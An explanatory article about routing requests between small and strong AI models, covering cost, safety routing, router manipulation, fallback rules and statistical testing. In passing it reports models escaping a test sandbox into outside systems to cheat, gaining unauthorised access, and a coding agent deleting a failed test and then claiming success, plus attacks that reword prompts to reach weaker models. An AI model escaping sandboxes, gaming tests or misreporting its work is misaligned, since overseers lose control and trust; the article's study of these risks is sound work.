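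Haiku's low price could offset some of this. For the price of one attempt with Sonnet 5.5, an attacker could buy 20 with Haiku, if both models used the same number of tokens per attempt. If each Haiku attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 49% of the time, slightly above Sonnet's 46.1%. But retrying would probably help much less than this, as with ordinary coding tasks.

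The calculation also fails for simple misuse. Software that secretly records someone's location is far easier to write than a multi-stage attack, and a current small model could probably write it. Obeying a hidden instruction to copy a customer list or deleting another team's file also takes no special skill. In an ordinary company, these problems are more likely than a sophisticated attack, and a model's low score on cyber challenges is little reason to think it won't cause them.

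Misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, raise a similar issue. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes a risk that arises when people rely heavily on an AI system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to act on its own and hide what it is doing. A small model is less likely to have that ability. But the company using the model controls how much people rely on it and what it can access, and a tiered system can give a small model a lot of work and extensive access.

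Recent incidents show that greater capability can make a model's misbehaviour more harmful. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to InternetUA, they were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, so this was cheating with unusually serious consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* then reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. A model with Haiku 5.5's cyber skills would have been much less likely to escape as OpenAI's models did.

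Anthropic has given some of its more capable models higher risk ratings. Its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 raises the risk rating for catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", though it attributes the change to uncertainty after recent incidents.

### When a model recognises a test

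Safety tests may also overstate how much safer stronger models are than weaker ones. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested than it would in real work, and more capable models should be better at detecting tests.

Small models can also recognise that they may be in a test, which makes their results harder to interpret. CMSWire reported that Haiku 4.5 misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 in Anthropic's automated assessment in October 2025, and that the company called it its safest model by that measure. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 omitted the full results of some more extreme tests, which were designed to elicit blackmail or attempted murder. Anthropic explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that the model often wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its behaviour there might not represent what it would do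 in reality.

Records of real work are less vulnerable to this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Those rates combine all the sessions, so they don't show whether small models were worse. A company that records which model did each piece of work could make that comparison itself.

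## Routing requests where safety is at stake

A tiered system can be less safe than separate tests of its models suggest, because the router determines which model receives a harmful request. If a share *w* of harmful requests goes to the small model, then

share of harmful requests answered = *w* × small model's rate + (1 − *w*) × strong model's rate

A request for a program that steals passwords can be one short, plain sentence, so a router may treat it as easy and send it to the small model. Suppose the small model answers 20% of harmful requests and the strong model answers 2%. If the router sends 70% of harmful requests to the small model, the same share as for its overall traffic, the system answers about 15% of them. If it sends 95% of them there, the system answers about 19%, almost as many as the small model would alone.

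### Routers that sort by subject

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025, published at EACL 2026), Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin tested whether routers respond to the difficulty of a request or only to its subject. They collected 50 harmful prompts and a set of simple requests, which a weak model handles as well as a strong one.

Three of the five routers were open-source versions of RouteLLM, which learned mainly from people's votes. Amazon sells the other two, one for Meta's models and one for Anthropic's. The table shows how often each router chose the strong model.

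| Router | Simple code | Easy programming puzzles | One-step arithmetic | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language model | 92% | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Amazon, Meta models | 32% | 24% | 70% | 69% |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 30% | 7% | 64% | 10% |

The open routers sent almost all code and arithmetic to the strong model, including problems such as 15 minus 62, but chose it much less often for writing tasks. Amazon's routers wasted less money on simple code, but still sent about two-thirds of the arithmetic to the strong model. Other routers are wasteful too. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) found that routers with a generous budget increasingly choose the most expensive model even when a cheaper one would do equally well.

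The harmful prompts, by contrast, mostly went to the weak model, Mistral-7B. The first router sent only two of the 50 to the strong model, GPT-4o. Mistral-7B answered every harmful prompt, while GPT-4o refused all those that made no attempt to get round its safeguards. On such prompts, GPT-4o alone answered none, but systems using the three open routers would answer about 96%, 92% and 52%, compared with 50% if a coin toss chose the model.

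Even GPT-4o answered 60% of the prompts in the most effective of the study's three attack settings. Using the strong model for every request would still have been much safer than using any of the open routers.

Kassem and colleagues suspect that the router sends harmful prompts to the weak model because of its training data. Of 48 harmful prompts that the router sent there, 45 closely resembled examples in that data, and the researchers suggest that someone could plant such examples deliberately. They didn't test a simpler possible explanation, that visitors who ask for something harmful may vote for the model that provides it. A router trained on such votes could learn that the strong model loses the vote when it refuses.

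The result may not carry over to small models with better safety training. Haiku 5.5 refused harmful computer-use requests more often than Opus 5.5, so a system that sent them all to Haiku would refuse more of them. The study also doesn't report how many harmful prompts the weaker Anthropic model answered, so Amazon's 10% shows where the prompts went but not how much harm resulted. A company that uses a downloaded model with little safety training has more reason to worry.

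### When people manipulate the router

An attacker can manipulate a router by changing the wording of a request but not its meaning. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four RouteLLM routers. An attacker might try to raise the operator's costs, lower the quality of answers, or get a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards. The routers were most vulnerable to attempts to raise costs.

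The danger again depends on the models, because an attacker gains from reaching the weak model only if it is less resistant to harmful prompts than the strong one. In Zhang and colleagues' set of 250 harmful prompts, which included established methods of getting round safeguards, the weak model gave harmful answers to 76% and the strong model to 10.4%. An attacker who could always reach the weak model would therefore succeed about seven times as often as one who always reached the strong model.

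Zhang and colleagues also built a detector that checks requests before they reach the router. It identified known attacks with over 99% accuracy and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary requests on average. However, an attacker who can study the detector may find a way past it.

If the system blocked every flagged request, it would turn away 25 ordinary requests in every 1,000 and annoy many users. Sending flagged requests to the strong model would be more tolerable, at about 33 cents each for a job the size of the time-zone change, but it would also let an attacker raise the bill. A spending limit for each user would contain the cost. Running the same safety check on every request, whichever model receives it, would also give attackers less reason to target the router.

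### When a refusal counts as a failure

A cascade has a related weakness. If it treats a refusal as a failed attempt, it passes the harmful request to another model, which may agree to it. Suppose the small model answers 16% of harmful requests and the strong model answers 20%, and their refusals are independent. The cascade then answers

16% + 84% × 20% = 33%

which is worse than either model alone. Real models probably refuse many of the same requests, so the increase would be smaller, but adding a second model can never make this kind of cascade refuse more.

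Safety checks also stop legitimate work, so treating every refusal as final has drawbacks too. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains how to retry a refused request on another Claude model and warns that harmless security, biology and machine-learning work can trigger a refusal. For Haiku 5.5, developers have to set up the retry in their own software. In a tiered system, the obvious choice for the retry is a stronger model, which might give more dangerous help if it complies. A safer rule is to separate refusals from ordinary failures and retry refused requests only on a model that the team has tested with harmful requests.

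Software can also miss a refusal. When Anthropic's safety checks decline a request, the developer's program receives a normal response, labeled as a refusal, instead of an error. A cascade that checks only for errors could accept an empty or half-finished answer as complete.

### Sending sensitive conversations to a reasoning model

Some companies use routing to make a system safer. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. A careless reply to a distressed message could do serious harm, even though the message may be easy to answer. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

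Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI had begun testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. He added that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 3 October 2025 report that the company had retrained the faster GPT-5 Instant to handle distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. OpenAI then sent conversations involving distress to Instant instead of Thinking when users had automatic model selection on or had chosen a model that doesn't reason. A fast model can therefore be the right choice for a high-stakes request if its developer has trained it for that purpose.

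OpenAI published its main evidence in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Automated tests used sets of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations to measure how often the model behaved as OpenAI wanted.

| Type of conversation | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious mental health symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
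| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

This is evidence that retraining worked, not that routing did. In another OpenAI comparison, which is closer to what the router changed, mental health clinicians judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, an older model that many users preferred. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If a router recognised 80% of the relevant conversations with GPT-4o and moved them to GPT-5, it would prevent roughly 31% to 42% of the undesired responses. The 80% is invented, because OpenAI's figures don't include the router's recall.

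Messages that suggest a risk of suicide are so rare that even an accurate router would switch models in many harmless conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would correctly flag 45 out of 100,000 messages and wrongly flag about 1,000. More than 95% of the switches would therefore be unnecessary.

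Many users noticed unnecessary switches. The Decoder described a technical analysis in which one user found that harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona often triggered a switch. It also reported that when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit, people complained that venting about work or describing violence in a fantasy game could trigger one. Some users relied on one model's consistent manner to organise their thoughts or cope with stress, and found the changes disruptive.

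Their other main objection was the lack of choice. Paying customers had selected one model but received answers from another, and they couldn't turn the router off. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching to inferior models* called the model picker "basically UI theater". The Decoder points out that Reddit's ChatGPT enthusiasts aren't typical users, so the complaints don't show how most people felt. But a clear notice of the switch would have addressed part of the objection while keeping the protection.

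Judging messages one at a time can also miss danger that builds up gradually. An ordinary question about medicine doses might need a different response after an hour of increasingly hopeless messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later changes meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and those on its cheapest subscription to reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. It also stopped routing messages from distressed users in these groups to specialised models, The Decoder reports. OpenAI justified the change by citing tests in which the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, matched or beat reasoning models on most safety measures. A person familiar with the decision said the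 slow reasoning models had also reduced the number of daily users.

If the default model really is as good as the stronger model in these conversations, removing the router loses little and avoids the harm done when the router misses a message. This is the strongest argument for improving the small model, since protection would then not depend on detecting who needs it.

### Sending dangerous requests to a less capable model

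Anthropic routes some requests in the opposite direction. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic's strongest models have skills that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. When an automated check flags a request in one of these areas, a less capable model may answer instead. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5.

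| Flagged request | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools or techniques for cyberattacks | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both useful and dangerous applications | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Some work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic's apps make this switch automatically, notify the user, and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead of getting an answer from the stronger model. Developers who use the models in their own software have to turn switching on.

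The reasoning is plausible because a less capable model is less likely to complete a sophisticated attack, as Haiku 5.5's low scores on cyberattack challenges showed. But Anthropic's guides don't include measurements of how much harm the fallbacks prevent, or how much weaker the fallback model is on the requests it receives.

The drawback for legitimate users is clearer. Anthropic calls the Fable safeguards "intentionally broad" and tells people doing security work to expect high fallback rates. It doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research. Many people who defend companies against hackers have faced high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded with a more permissive model for defenders it has vetted. Anthropic also runs verification programmes for security and biology work,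 so the decision depends on who the user is as well as what they ask.

Hidden switches caused further objections. Fable 5's restriction on building frontier language models was at first invisible to users, and Fortune (2026) reported complaints that it would slow AI development. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that everyone except the company with the leading model should be able to use that model to build frontier language models. Anthropic kept the restriction but made the switches visible.

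OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page explains that Codex, the company's coding product, could send work resembling a cyberattack to the less capable GPT-5.2. Some users had already been rerouted when OpenAI promised to add notices, in a discussion on its developer forum titled *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns users when a request needs extra safety checks and lets them choose between waiting and retrying with a faster, possibly less capable model.

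A visible notice also protects reliability. If a developer asks Fable for a difficult fix and unknowingly gets an answer from Opus 4.8, the developer will blame Fable for any mistake, and the team will record the result as Fable's. Anthropic's checks also cover files and search results, so text the developer didn't write may trigger the switch. For example, a test file containing a sample attack could trigger it during ordinary work on the online shop.

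The fallback can last beyond the flagged request. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. For developers who use Anthropic's own fallback service, later requests in the conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. A tiered system that escalates to Fable should therefore record which model answered each request.

### Choosing by stakes or by difficulty

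Routing by difficulty asks which model can do the job. Routing by stakes asks what happens if the result is bad, or if the model gives dangerous help. The best model can differ even between requests that look equally easy:

| Request | Main danger | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Change a heading on the shop's website | An obvious mistake that is easy to fix | Small model |
| Speed up an internal sales report | Wasted time on a difficult job | Small model first, with escalation |
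| Let managers cancel orders | A mistake that gives other staff access | Strong model and a careful review |
| Reply to a distressed customer | A careless or harmful answer | Model that does best in tests of such conversations, or a person |
| Write a program that steals passwords | A working program | Refusal, whichever model receives it |

A team whose router sorts requests by difficulty can add a rule for high-stakes requests. Suppose 200 of 10,000 coding requests could each cause $1,000 of damage if the result is wrong. The small model fails on 5% of these and the strong model, Opus, on 2%, but the router sends only half of them to Opus because the others look easy. The team can expect seven failures. A rule that sends all 200 to Opus reduces that to four, saving $3,000 in expected damage. If the rule also sends 500 ordinary requests to Opus by mistake, the 600 extra uses cost about $200.

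On these invented figures, the rule would be worth having even if false alarms far outnumbered correct flags. False alarms do little harm here because the ordinary requests still get good answers. They do much more harm when a rule sends legitimate security work to a weaker model or blocks it, so such a rule needs higher precision.

The wording of a request is often a poor guide to its stakes. "Let managers cancel orders too" changes permissions without mentioning security, and someone with bad intentions can choose words that sound harmless. The files and tools involved are better evidence, so a team can require the strong model for any change to the login code, and a person's approval before any model deletes customer records. Rewording the request doesn't get around these rules if the surrounding software enforces them and the model can't change them.

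## Testing a tiered system before and after it goes live

The best way to measure how much quality a tiered system loses is to run it and the strong model on its own on the same real tasks. A few hundred tasks are enough to reveal a large loss, but finding rare failures takes thousands. The results go out of date when the models or the requests change.

### Setting up the comparison

The test tasks should be a random sample of the team's own recent requests, including vague messages and long conversations. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* explains that doing well in evaluations was only part of the problem for Copilot's "Auto" setting. In real use, conversations grow longer, tasks shift, and developers write in many languages. The team should leave out any task it used to tune the router.

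The next step is to group the tasks by the cost of failure, because a random sample contains few of the tasks that matter most. If 2% of the online shop's requests affect payments or permissions, a sample of 2,000 will include about 40 of them. Even if the system gets all 40 right, its true failure rate on such work could be as high as 7%. The team could instead test 1,000 high-stakes tasks and 1,000 ordinary ones, then weight the results. If the system fails on 3% of the high-stakes tasks and 6% of the others, its failure rate on normal traffic is

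0.02 × 3% + 0.98 × 6% = 5.9%

and not the 4.5% that the unweighted sample suggests.

The tiered system and the strong model then each attempt every task, with the same starting files and tools. The small model should also attempt every task alone, because its results are needed later to calculate what random assignment would achieve.

*Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default* (Masseboeuf, 2026) describes a small test of this kind at the tyre company Michelin. Masseboeuf ran six coding tasks three times each on GPT-5.6 Luna, Sonnet 5 and Auto, with a script for each task to check the result. Masseboeuf also sent Auto about 700 requests in all, repeating some of them dozens of times to see what changed which model it chose. Michelin then replaced Auto as the default with Luna, one of the two cheapest models it offers. Eighteen runs per option can reveal a very bad option, but even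 if all 18 succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 15%.

Graders shouldn't know which system produced the results. *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say* (Eisele, 2026) cites a study of novelty bias in which 48 people used pairs of functionally identical products presented as old and new. Tests are the best way to grade code because a model's name can't influence the outcome. For anything that needs judgement, the team can remove the names, put the results in random order and ask a person to grade them. The strong model is a poor judge because it would be grading its own work.

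The last comparison is with random assignment at equal cost, which LiteLLM approximated by shuffling its router's choices. Suppose the test gives these invented results:

| System | Failure rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 alone | 10% | 0.85 cents |
| Random 34% of tasks to Opus 5.5 | 8.3% | 12 cents |
| Tiered system | 7% | 12 cents |
| Opus 5.5 alone | 5% | 34 cents |

The tiered system fails on 3 fewer tasks per 100 than Haiku. Using Opus more often accounts for 1.7 of those, and choosing the right tasks for it accounts for only the other 1.3. The benefit of choosing well can be modest in practice too. In *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026), a router that divided multiple-choice questions between a small model and a reasoning model used 12–19% less computing than random assignment at the same error rate.

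### Severe failures behind a good average

Sellers often report the share of the strong model's quality that their router retains. That figure can look excellent even when the system causes much more damage. Here is an invented example with 10,000 requests:

| | Strong model | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,500 | 9,450 |
| Ordinary failures, at $10 each | 498 | 538 |
| Severe failures, at $10,000 each | 2 | 12 |
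| Total damage | $24,980 | $125,380 |

The tiered system retains 99.5% of the strong model's quality and saves $2,200 at the prices above, but it causes about $100,000 more damage. Even with that damage, its average quality could be higher than the strong model's if it got more of the easy requests right. A team should therefore set a separate limit for severe failures and review each one.

### How many tasks the test needs

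A small difference between two systems takes a surprisingly large test to detect. If each system gets its own set of tasks, the number of tasks per system is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two failure rates. A test of this size has 80% power, meaning it would detect a real difference that large four times out of five. It would also report a difference 5% of the time when there was none.

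| Failure rates to tell apart | Tasks per system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 7% and 5% | 2,200 |
| 6% and 5% | 8,200 |

Giving both systems the same tasks usually reduces these numbers, because the systems tend to fail on the same hard tasks and only tasks where their results differ help tell them apart. Suppose the tiered system fails alone on 4% of tasks, the strong model fails alone on 2%, and both fail on 3%. Telling their failure rates of 7% and 5% apart then takes about 1,200 tasks, or 2,400 runs instead of 4,400. If the two systems' failures were unrelated, the test would still need about 2,200 tasks, each run on both systems.

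When a router sends a request straight to the strong model, one test run can count for both the tiered system and the strong model alone, which saves more runs. This doesn't work for a cascade that passes the small model's files or notes to the strong model, because they can change how well the strong model does.

For severe failures, a team usually hopes to see none at all. If none occur in *n* independent tasks, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

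1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Zero failures in 300 tasks is evidence of a failure rate below about 1%, and zero in 3,000 is evidence of a rate below about 0.1%. One failure in 3,000 raises that limit to about 0.16%. The tasks also need to be varied, because 3,000 versions of the same request provide little evidence about other requests.

Even a perfect result on 3,000 tasks may not show that a tiered system saves more than its failures cost. If a severe failure costs $10,000, a failure rate of 0.1% means an average loss of $10 per task, while the tiered system in the example saves 22 cents per task. Showing that the average loss is below 22 cents would take about 136,000 tasks without a severe failure. The true rate may be far below 0.1%, but no ordinary team can prove that by testing. For the most dangerous actions, a fixed rule, such as requiring a person's approval, is more practical.

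### Why the cheapest passing router often disappoints

Teams usually test several router settings and pick the cheapest that meets their target. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on stored answers from 19 groups of tasks. Each router had to keep its error rate below a limit and answer a minimum share of requests. The researchers built the routers with 20% of the data, chose the cheapest that met both requirements on another 20%, and checked it on the remaining 60%.

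About 32% of the chosen routers then missed at least one requirement, by an average of 3.2 percentage points. For more than half of these, the only failure was answering too few requests, so the 32% overstates how often routers made too many errors. Routers that learned from the text of past requests did no better, with 34% missing a requirement.

A router can pass a test by luck, and testing more routers makes it more likely that at least one will. Suppose a team tests ten router settings that all have a true failure rate of 6%, and the limit is 5%. On a test of 500 tasks, each has about a 20% chance of passing. If their results were independent, there would be an 89% chance that at least one passed, and the team would then choose a router that was too unreliable.

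A safety margin makes a chosen router less likely to fail later. When Hu and colleagues required routers to beat both requirements by 5 percentage points, 7% of the chosen routers failed later, and with a 10-point margin fewer than 2% did. An acceptable router was still available in 86% of cases with the 10-point margin, compared with 92% with no margin. But the error limits in this study were 30%, 50% and 70%. A team that wants at most 5% errors can't beat that limit by 10 points, so it needs a larger test instead.

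The researchers' own method combines a margin with an estimate of uncertainty for each router. It reduced later failures to 0.7%, but the routers it chose cost more than twice as much to run on average. All these results come from stored answers, so they don't include the effects of model updates or changes in live traffic.

### A router with an error limit

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, build the uncertainty into the router itself. Their "conformal gate" sets a limit on under-routing among the requests that the cheap model keeps. It works in four steps:

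1. Run both models on past questions, and label a question unsafe if the cheap model got it wrong and the expensive one got it right.
2. Train a simple classifier to score how likely a question is to be safe, using only its text.
3. Take separate labelled questions and, for each possible cut-off score, count how many the cheap model would keep and how many of those are unsafe.
4. Choose the lowest cut-off for which a cautious estimate of the unsafe share stays within the limit.

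The cautious estimate provides the guarantee. If the cheap model would keep 400 questions and 60 of them are unsafe, the observed share is 15%, but the true share could be as high as about 17.5% at 90% confidence. This cut-off would be acceptable with a limit of 20% but not 16%.

Uddin and Bauer tested the gate with two old models, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4. GPT-4 cost 24.5 times as much as Mixtral. They used school mathematics problems with a limit of 30% and general knowledge questions with a limit of 20%. The ordinary cut-off in the table is the lowest one that met the limit on a sample, with no allowance for uncertainty.

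| Questions | Method | Kept by the cheap model | Unsafe among those kept | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Conformal gate | 37% | 28.0% | 35% |
| | Ordinary cut-off | 60% | 31.7% | 58% |
| | Cheap model for everything | 100% | 35.4% | 97% |
| General knowledge | Conformal gate | 90% | 19.1% | 87% |
| | Ordinary cut-off | 93% | 19.6% | 90% |
| | Cheap model for everything | 100% | 21.6% | 97% |

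The gate met both limits, while the ordinary cut-off missed one. Uddin and Bauer call this their key finding, but the miss amounts to about 11 of roughly 670 questions the cheap model kept, which chance could explain. They also split the data only once, so it isn't clear how often the result would repeat.

Few companies would accept limits as high as 20% or 30%. To see whether a stricter limit is realistic, a team can calculate how many times as likely the gate must be to keep a safe request as an unsafe one:

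*C* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *L*) / (*sL*)

Here *s* is the share of requests that are safe and *L* is the limit. For the general knowledge questions, *C* is 1.1, so the gate hardly needed to tell safe questions from unsafe ones. With a limit of 5%, *C* would be 5.2. Uddin and Bauer think a classifier as simple as theirs typically can't achieve anything above 2. A better small model makes the task easier by raising *s*, but a team with 95% safe requests and a limit of 1% still has a *C* of 5.2.

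Strict limits also need a lot of labelled data. To support a limit of 1% at 90% confidence, the gate must keep at least 230 labelled questions, none of them unsafe. *CopRoute* (2026), which applies a related method to pools of 100 or more models, finds that the lowest limit it can certify depends on the amount of labelled data and on how often all the models in the pool fail on the same question.

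Uddin and Bauer count a question that both models get wrong as safe, so the cheap model's total failure rate can be higher than their limit. They also label each answer as either right or wrong, which suits a mathematics problem better than a large code change.

### Why a change in requests undermines the limit

The guarantee assumes that new requests and the labelled ones are random draws from the same pool. Suppose that 90% of the requests the shop's small model keeps are display changes and 10% are permission changes. If 1% of the display changes and 20% of the permission changes are unsafe, the overall unsafe share is 2.9%, which is within a limit of 4%.

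The shop then starts a project to give its branches new staff roles, and permission changes rise to 30% of what the small model keeps. The unsafe share becomes

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%

although neither the models nor the router have changed. Someone who searches for harmful requests that the gate will misjudge can cause the same problem deliberately.

The permission changes were a problem even before the project began, because the limit applied only to the average. Setting a separate limit for each group would have revealed this, but each group would then need enough labelled examples of its own. At a minimum, a team should track how much of each kind of work goes to the small model and recalibrate the gate when the mix changes.

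### Finding silent errors in live work

Reviewing only the tasks that the system escalated, which already look suspicious, misses every silent error. The 1,000-task cascade described earlier escalated 139 tasks and accepted the small model's answer to the other 861, of which 45 were wrong. A review of all 139 would find the strong model's roughly 22 failures but none of the 45 silent errors. It would also reveal 34 unnecessary escalations, which might persuade the team to make the check less strict and let more errors through.

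A team can estimate silent errors only by reviewing a random sample of the tasks that the system accepted. If it reviews 200 tasks and finds 10 errors, the true rate is probably between 2% and 9%. A sample of that size is enough to notice a serious problem, but not a rise from 5% to 7%. The team can combine several months of results for a better estimate, as long as the system hasn't changed.

High-stakes tasks warrant a higher sampling rate. Suppose a team reviews one in 10 accepted high-stakes tasks and one in 100 of the others. Each high-stakes error it finds then represents about 10 such errors, and each ordinary error about 100, so finding 3 high-stakes errors and 2 ordinary ones suggests about 230 silent errors in total. Every accepted task must have some chance of being selected, including those the small model seemed most confident about.

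To save time, the strong model can redo the sampled tasks from the original requests, and a person can review the cases where the results differ. The person should also check some of the matching results, because the two models may have made the same mistake.

How many random checks a team needs depends on how its small model tends to fail. Fronset's *When to Escalate From the Small Model* (2026) compares two models on a text classification task. Qwen 3.7 Plus failed mostly by giving terse output, so software can catch most of its failures. Muse Spark 1.3 failed mostly by picking the wrong category, and a team would need random checks to find many of those errors.

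The team also needs a record of each task so that it can trace an error to its cause:

- the type of task and what a failure could cost
- the router's scores, the model it chose and the reason
- the exact model version, effort setting and instructions
- any escalation or fallback, and what triggered it
- the cost, the time taken and the results of any tests
- whether the developer accepted the work, edited it, asked for a stronger model or later undid the change

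Commercial tools record some of this. Copilot's log shows which model Auto chose, four scores for the request and whether a fallback occurred. But Masseboeuf found that the confidence value described in Copilot's software documentation never appeared. LiteLLM's router records when it moved a task to a stronger model because the agent was stuck. Developers' own requests for the strong model are probably the most useful item on the list, because a developer who regularly makes them after seeing the small model's work has found tasks that the router should have sent to the strong model.

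### When to test again

A new model version can change how often the small model fails, which tasks it fails on and whether its errors are visible.

In August 2026, *coding-router*'s developers found that their router for programming tasks had relied on outdated results. The model Luna, at its maximum effort setting, had a published score of 0.946 but scored only 0.687 when they retested it. According to their changelog, a router using the old scores "never escalates", since those scores would not justify paying for a stronger model. The developers ran 1,130 new trials, covering ten combinations of model and effort setting on 113 tasks.

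A model can also change without getting a new name. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at some ChatGPT settings, and accidentally shortened it at the "Extended" setting too. Until OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February, customers who chose the longest reasoning got less than before under the same model and setting names.

Running a small, fixed set of tasks every day can catch a sudden drop in performance. If a system normally gets 90% of 200 tasks right, chance alone could move the score by about four points either way. A fall to 80% would be a clear warning, but a fall to 88% would not. The full comparison with the strong model is worth repeating after any change to either model, the router, the coding tool or its instructions.

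Before switching to a new router configuration, a company can run it in the background on live requests while users still get results from the old one. LiteLLM suggests starting this "shadow" test with the company's busiest team. If an agent can change files or send messages, the background copy has to run in an isolated environment, or the same action might happen twice.

### GPT-5's router

OpenAI's router for GPT-5, which switched between fast and reasoning models, failed on its first day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on 8 August 2025 that the "autoswitcher" had broken the day before and had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Willison (2025) and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) both quote him. Both accounts rely on Altman's statement, which is enough to establish the fault but not how many answers it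 affected.

Users still got answers during the fault, so a monitor that only looked for error messages could have missed it. Tracking which model handles each request is a better safeguard. If a router normally sends 7% of requests to the strong model, the chance that 100 random requests in a row go to the small model is less than 0.1%. A busy service could detect such a fault within seconds.

Altman also announced changes to how the router chose a model, and promised to show users which model was answering. Within days, OpenAI added manual "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

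Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Automatic routing therefore meant more expensive answers and longer waits than when people chose models for themselves.

In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and those on the cheapest plan but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. In its release note, quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said it did this "to maximize choice", and free users could still select a reasoning model by hand. OpenAI also told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience, which fits the reported drop in daily users. Saving money may have been another reason.

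A router can improve answers and still fail because people don't want to wait for them, so a test should measure delays as well as errors. Delays matter less when a coding agent is working in the background than when someone is waiting for a reply in a chat.

OpenAI later made automatic switching less prominent for paying customers too. In March 2026, it moved the feature into a "Configure" menu, according to a copy of the announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the main chat model has depended on the user's subscription since October 2026. Free users and those on the cheapest plan get GPT-6 Luna, and most others get GPT-6 Sol.

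### What would make a developer trust the router

Eisele, who works on AI coding tools at IBM, wants the convenience of automatic routing but also wants to see and influence the choice of model. In Eisele's example, a service creates duplicate orders after a timeout. Finding the setting that controls retries may be easy, but working out what happened after the other system saved the order takes investigation. A developer who sees the small model getting stuck on that investigation should be able to ask for a stronger one.

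Eisele also wants to inspect the history of the work to see which material the assistant used, which of its statements it verified, and when it began to rely on an assumption. This history helps a developer decide what to do next. For example, if the assistant never read the right file, a stronger model may not help until someone provides that file.

Finally, Eisele would judge a router by what it costs to reach an acceptable change, including the developer's time. Suppose developers accept 70% of Haiku's changes and 85% of Opus's, and each rejected change wastes $5 of their time. With the time-zone job's prices, the costs per accepted change are

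Haiku: ($0.0085 + 0.30 × $5) / 0.70 = $2.16

Opus: ($0.34 + 0.15 × $5) / 0.85 = $1.28

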